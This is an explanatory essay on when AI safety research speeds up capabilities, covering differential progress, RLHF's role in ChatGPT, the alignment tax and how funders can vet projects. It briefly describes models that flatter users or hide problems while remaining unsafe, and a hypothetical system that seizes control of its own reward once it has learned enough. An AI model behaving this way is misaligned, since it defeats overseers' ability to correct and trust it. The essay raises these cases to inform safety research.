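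New donors add less independence if they rely on the same advice. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and it offers to build a set of grants for each of them. Their money can reach groups that Good Ventures avoids, but the same staff influence where it goes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses its own recommenders, so it is a better check on Coefficient Giving's judgement, but its 2026 budget would be at most about 4% of what Good Ventures planned to spend on AI.

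## When safety research speeds up AI capabilities

Critics say that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI brought dangerous AI systems closer. Safety research can do the same if its methods also make AI systems more capable. The harm grows as more of the field adopts such a method, because every researcher who improves it adds to the capability gains.

Hendrycks and Woodside call the side effect a capabilities externality. The term covers advances in general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and helpfulness, but not specialised uses such as climate modelling. They don't think such advances are always bad, because a more capable system may avoid more accidents. But it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goal. They therefore want differential progress, which is improvement in safety beyond what general gains in capability would have brought.

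### Moving along the trend or lifting it

Their example is anomaly detection in programs that classify images. They plotted each program's accuracy on ImageNet against its AUC for detection, which measures how well it ranks anomalies above normal images. More accurate programs tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher can raise the detection score just by building a better classifier. But the trend line reaches an AUC of only about 88% at perfect accuracy. Going higher requires a method that improves detection without relying on accuracy.

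A small example with invented figures shows how to tell the two apart. Five ordinary classifiers have accuracies of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, and detection scores of 71, 75, 76, 79 and 79. For each classifier, multiply its distance from the average accuracy (70) by its distance from the average score (76). These products add up to 100, and the squared distances in accuracy add up to 250. The best-fitting line therefore has a slope of 100/250 = 0.4:

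expected score = 48 + 0.4 × accuracy

A method's residual is its actual score minus the expected one. The table compares three new systems.

| New system | Accuracy | Detection score | Expected score | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 70% classifier with a separate detector added | 70 | 82 | 76 | +6 |
| A larger classifier | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| A classifier trained by a new method | 85 | 84 | 82 | +2 |

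The third system has the best score, so it would lead a leaderboard. But its higher accuracy would predict 6 of the 8 points it gains over the ordinary 70% classifier. The added detector makes the most differential progress and is the only one of the three clearly off the trend. With just five classifiers to fit the line, the 95% margin for a new one is about 4 points at 70% accuracy and 5 points at 85%.

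A method can also have a positive residual while making detection worse. If it cut accuracy from 70 to 60 and the detection score from 76 to 74, its residual would be +2. Hendrycks and Woodside note that developers are less likely to use a method that reduces capabilities.

Average scores also hide rare failures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the 0.1% of cases where a system fails are more informative than its 99.9% score, because a safety claim has to rule those cases out. Raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents nine in ten failures but adds only 0.09 percentage points to the score. Hendrycks and Mazeika instead count "nines of reliability", which rise from three to four with the same improvement. For rare failures, a researcher should therefore fit the trend to nines rather than percentages.

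### Making safety improve faster with scale

Many abilities improve in a regular way as developers spend more on training, a pattern known as a scaling law. Some measures of safety do too. Hendrycks and Woodside want research to make safety improve faster relative to capability as scale increases. A new idea can give a one-time improvement at every scale, or it can make each further increase in scale help more.

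Suppose a model fails a safety test 10% of the time, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fifth of the failures. One new method halves the failure rate at every level of computing power. Another has no effect at the current level but makes each tenfold increase remove half of the failures.

| Computing power | No new method | Failures halved at every size | Faster improvement with scale |
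| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 times | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| 100 times | 6.4% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 times | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

The second method overtakes the first at about 30 times the current computing power. If errors on ordinary tasks also halve with each tenfold increase, only the second method lets safety keep pace with capability. Testing only one model would not reveal this advantage, so researchers need to try a method on models of several sizes before judging it.

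### How a safety technique became part of ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed case of a capabilities externality. For a language model, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

chance that people prefer answer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

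Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explains why he worked on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they liked. He expected this to fail when people could not judge the consequences, and he wanted to work on that problem. But most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so few cared how it might fail later. After the 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots, a larger OpenAI team led by Geoffrey Irving finished a first project on language models in 2019. Other colleagues later put the technique into products.

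In 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training a model on people's preferences across summarising, programming and other general tasks can amount to making it more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. They suggested modelling lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. They also warned that making models more truthful can mean making them more accurate, which is a capability. Researchers could avoid much of this side effect by working on honesty (reporting what the model holds to be true) and calibration.

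ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users within two months of its release, according to an estimate by the bank UBS. RLHF had made it more polite and easier to direct than earlier chatbots. ChatGPT's success changed language research and pushed Google and Microsoft into a race.

### How much RLHF sped up AI

In a footnote he added long after publishing the post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020 and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He thought that other companies would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

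The main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano replied that increasing investment by 2% to 5% might bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer, and that the whole ChatGPT release might have brought it one to four weeks closer. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go to companies trying to build very advanced AI.

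None of these figures is a measurement, but researchers can test part of the disagreement. OpenAI trained one version of its model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and used reinforcement learning with a reward model for the next, text-davinci-003. Christiano considered the difference between them modest. He credited ChatGPT's success more to its free, convenient chat window and to improvements in the underlying model that the public had not yet noticed. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. Both also depended on human ratings, so the comparison shows at most what reinforcement learning added, not how ChatGPT would have done without human feedback.

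The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was not a viable product. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about its training, and Microsoft may just have trained it badly.

Others might have developed RLHF soon anyway, since companies had used people's preferences to improve search, advertising and translation for years. The critic replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built the technique into its own models, except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind had described a chatbot trained this way, Sparrow, in September 2022, but Irving had moved there by then and was one of Sparrow's authors, so this was not an independent discovery either. The early record therefore can't show how long people without links to the original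 team would have taken. Since the 2017 method was commercially valuable and fairly simple once language models were good enough, a delay of many years seems unlikely, but a year or two is quite plausible. That is much longer than a few days, although losing one technique would not have delayed all AI progress by the same amount.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's defence undermined itself, because his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that developing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right about both, but if his team made RLHF arrive only slightly earlier, the safety work that depends on it probably also arrived only slightly earlier.

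### Whether it made later safety work possible

Christiano has one good reason to think the benefits came before the harm. His team worked on RLHF early enough that safety researchers could learn from it for several years before companies had much use for it.

Later work did build on RLHF. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, calls RLHF "a solid baseline and building block" for more complicated methods. One of these is constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, replacing some human comparisons. Constitutional AI still uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. RLHF also gave researchers realistic failures to study, such as models that tell people what they want to hear, though RLHF itself encourages some of these failures.

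The early start was less useful than Christiano had hoped. He expected more advanced methods, such as having models debate each other while a person judges, to work on fairly small language models. He later said he had underestimated the model size needed by about two orders of magnitude. He considered this the best argument that his work had little impact, because researchers could have studied something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF. RLHF clearly made later safety work possible, but it is much less clear that this work needed RLHF as early as 2017.

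Critics also worry that RLHF hides problems, because a model can learn to avoid looking bad while remaining unsafe. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes. His answer is reasonable for researchers, who can choose what to study, but less reassuring for customers and managers, who mostly see only the finished product.

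### What safety methods cost in performance

Safety methods can also reduce a model's abilities, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. For models that reason before they answer, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance has not fallen. For example, a model whose score falls from 80% to 74% has a tax of 6 points.

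*Safety Tax* (2025) examined a common process in which developers train a model to reason and then train it to be safe. Learning to reason made the model less safe. The safety training restored its safety but reduced its reasoning ability. Making a model more capable therefore doesn't always make it safer.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the safety tax, so *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far in defining it as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several of these methods, such as using shorter examples of reasoning and leaving the parameters that matter most for reasoning unchanged. *SAVeR²* proposes training on moderately difficult problems with rewards that can be checked. These studies mostly test particular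 models on particular benchmarks, so they don't establish how large the tax is for safety methods in general.

The survey also reports that RLHF can make a model worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. A researcher who applied Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposed test to those abilities might have concluded that RLHF had no capabilities externality, yet RLHF helped launch one of the fastest-growing products in history. Its side effect was mainly that people found the model more useful. Hendrycks and Woodside count helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, so their definition covers this case, but a standard accuracy test can miss it.

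Lowering the tax also has mixed effects. It makes developers more likely to adopt a safety method, as intended, but it also lets them sell a more capable safe model than they could before. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may themselves hold back capabilities, because developers can't make good use of systems they can't control. If so, a method that solves such a problem could speed up AI even if it leaves every benchmark score unchanged.

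### Should safety researchers avoid side effects?

Hendrycks and Woodside think safety researchers can usually avoid speeding up capabilities. They say that almost no paper on robustness to attacks has improved ordinary accuracy, and that many anomaly detectors work on a finished model without improving it. Some researchers say they need more capable systems to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such systems, and that other people will build them anyway. They also reject the argument that the company with the best motives should race ahead, since nobody can count on keeping a large lead.

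Hendrycks and Woodside accept that safety research may have some commercial effect. Any system that looks safe is easier to sell, so even pure safety research could bring dangerous systems slightly closer. They think this effect is very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities. They add that anyone who objected to every such effect would also have to stop discussing AI risk, because discussing it draws attention and investment to AI.

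Christiano argues that useful safety methods will often make systems more useful, and that a field that avoided such methods would be bad at putting its ideas into practice. He compares avoiding them to opposing improvements to the tax code in order to keep taxes painful and turn the public against them. He also warns of an overhang, in which people underestimate what AI can do and then catch up suddenly. He would rather researchers study dangerous behaviour in real systems while progress is gradual, because he expects most effective safety work to happen when systems are close to posing a risk.

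The overhang argument depends on how much of the lost time companies would later make up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability for safety work. Slower progress gives them more time at each level, unless it ends in the sudden jump that Christiano fears. He may be right about an ability that a model already has but nobody has noticed. It is much less obvious that companies would make up all the lost time if nobody had found a way to make their models usable.

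Research into a danger can also show developers how to make AI systems more capable. In a hypothetical example from the discussion of Christiano's post, an AI system learns to take control of its own reward, and stops when a researcher arranges for it to be punished for coming close. A colleague doubts that this safeguard would work on more capable systems, so the two also reward the system for exploring. It then behaves well until it has learned enough about its surroundings to take control of its reward again. In the process, the researchers have shown other developers that rewarding exploration makes systems more capable. Christiano replied that researchers can give a weak system the motive and opportunity to misbehave without making it more capable. That would avoid most of the problem, but only if the weak system resembles future ones closely enough for researchers to learn from it.

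Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, objects more broadly. He thinks the basic danger is the power that very advanced AI would give people, for instance to design biological weapons, even if the systems never escape human control. In his view, alignment brings that power closer by making such systems easier to sell. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies have their own reasons to pay for it, with RLHF as his example. He would rather see work on governance and defences outside the companies. A comment on *The case for stopping AI safety research* goes further and equates alignment with capabilities research.

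Nielsen's argument is strongest as advice to funders. If companies will pay for a kind of safety work anyway, a charity's money probably does more good elsewhere. But those companies can also replace an alignment researcher who quits, so quitting may hardly slow them down. Nielsen also gives too little weight to the danger that advanced systems escape control, which would be serious even if nobody wanted to misuse them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the trade-off between loss of control and misuse as an empirical question. It suggests looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving users such fine control over a system's behaviour.

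Automating AI research could make this problem more urgent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI systems may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. Safety work would then fall behind even if it did nothing to advance capabilities.

### What to check before starting a project

A researcher can begin by measuring a method's effect on both the safety goal and general capabilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. To tell whether a gain is differential, the researcher also needs scores from enough existing models to fit a trend, preferably at several sizes. Ren and colleagues recommend a similar check for benchmarks. RLHF shows that the capability tests should include usefulness. One simple test is to ask people which of two models they would rather use for ordinary work, without telling them which has had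 the safety training.

The researcher should next check who else would do the work, and when. If companies already want the method, the project probably changes little. If only safety researchers are interested, the project may bring both its benefits and its side effects forward by years. The researcher should also be able to name the later safety work that depends on the project and explain why it can't start without it. Christiano could name such work in 2017, but he was wrong about how soon it would be possible, so a small trial of the later work is more useful than a plan.

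A funder can then compare the benefit with a rough estimate of the harm. About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025. If a project brings dangerous AI one week closer, the field loses a week of preparation, or about 21 person-years. The project should be worth more than 21 years of an average safety researcher's work. By this measure, Christiano's estimate of four days implies a loss of about 12 person-years. The critic's estimate, with half of ChatGPT's 8 to 16 weeks credited to RLHF, implies a loss of 85 to 170. The actual loss could be greater because the lost time would come at the end, when the field may be larger and, by Christiano's account, safety work will be most effective.

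This calculation covers only lost time, so the funder should also ask who could misuse the method. *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of this risk. Nielsen would ask whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society. A useful safety method can still be worth funding if it makes AI companies more powerful instead, but the funder should be able to explain why the company that benefits isn't paying for it.
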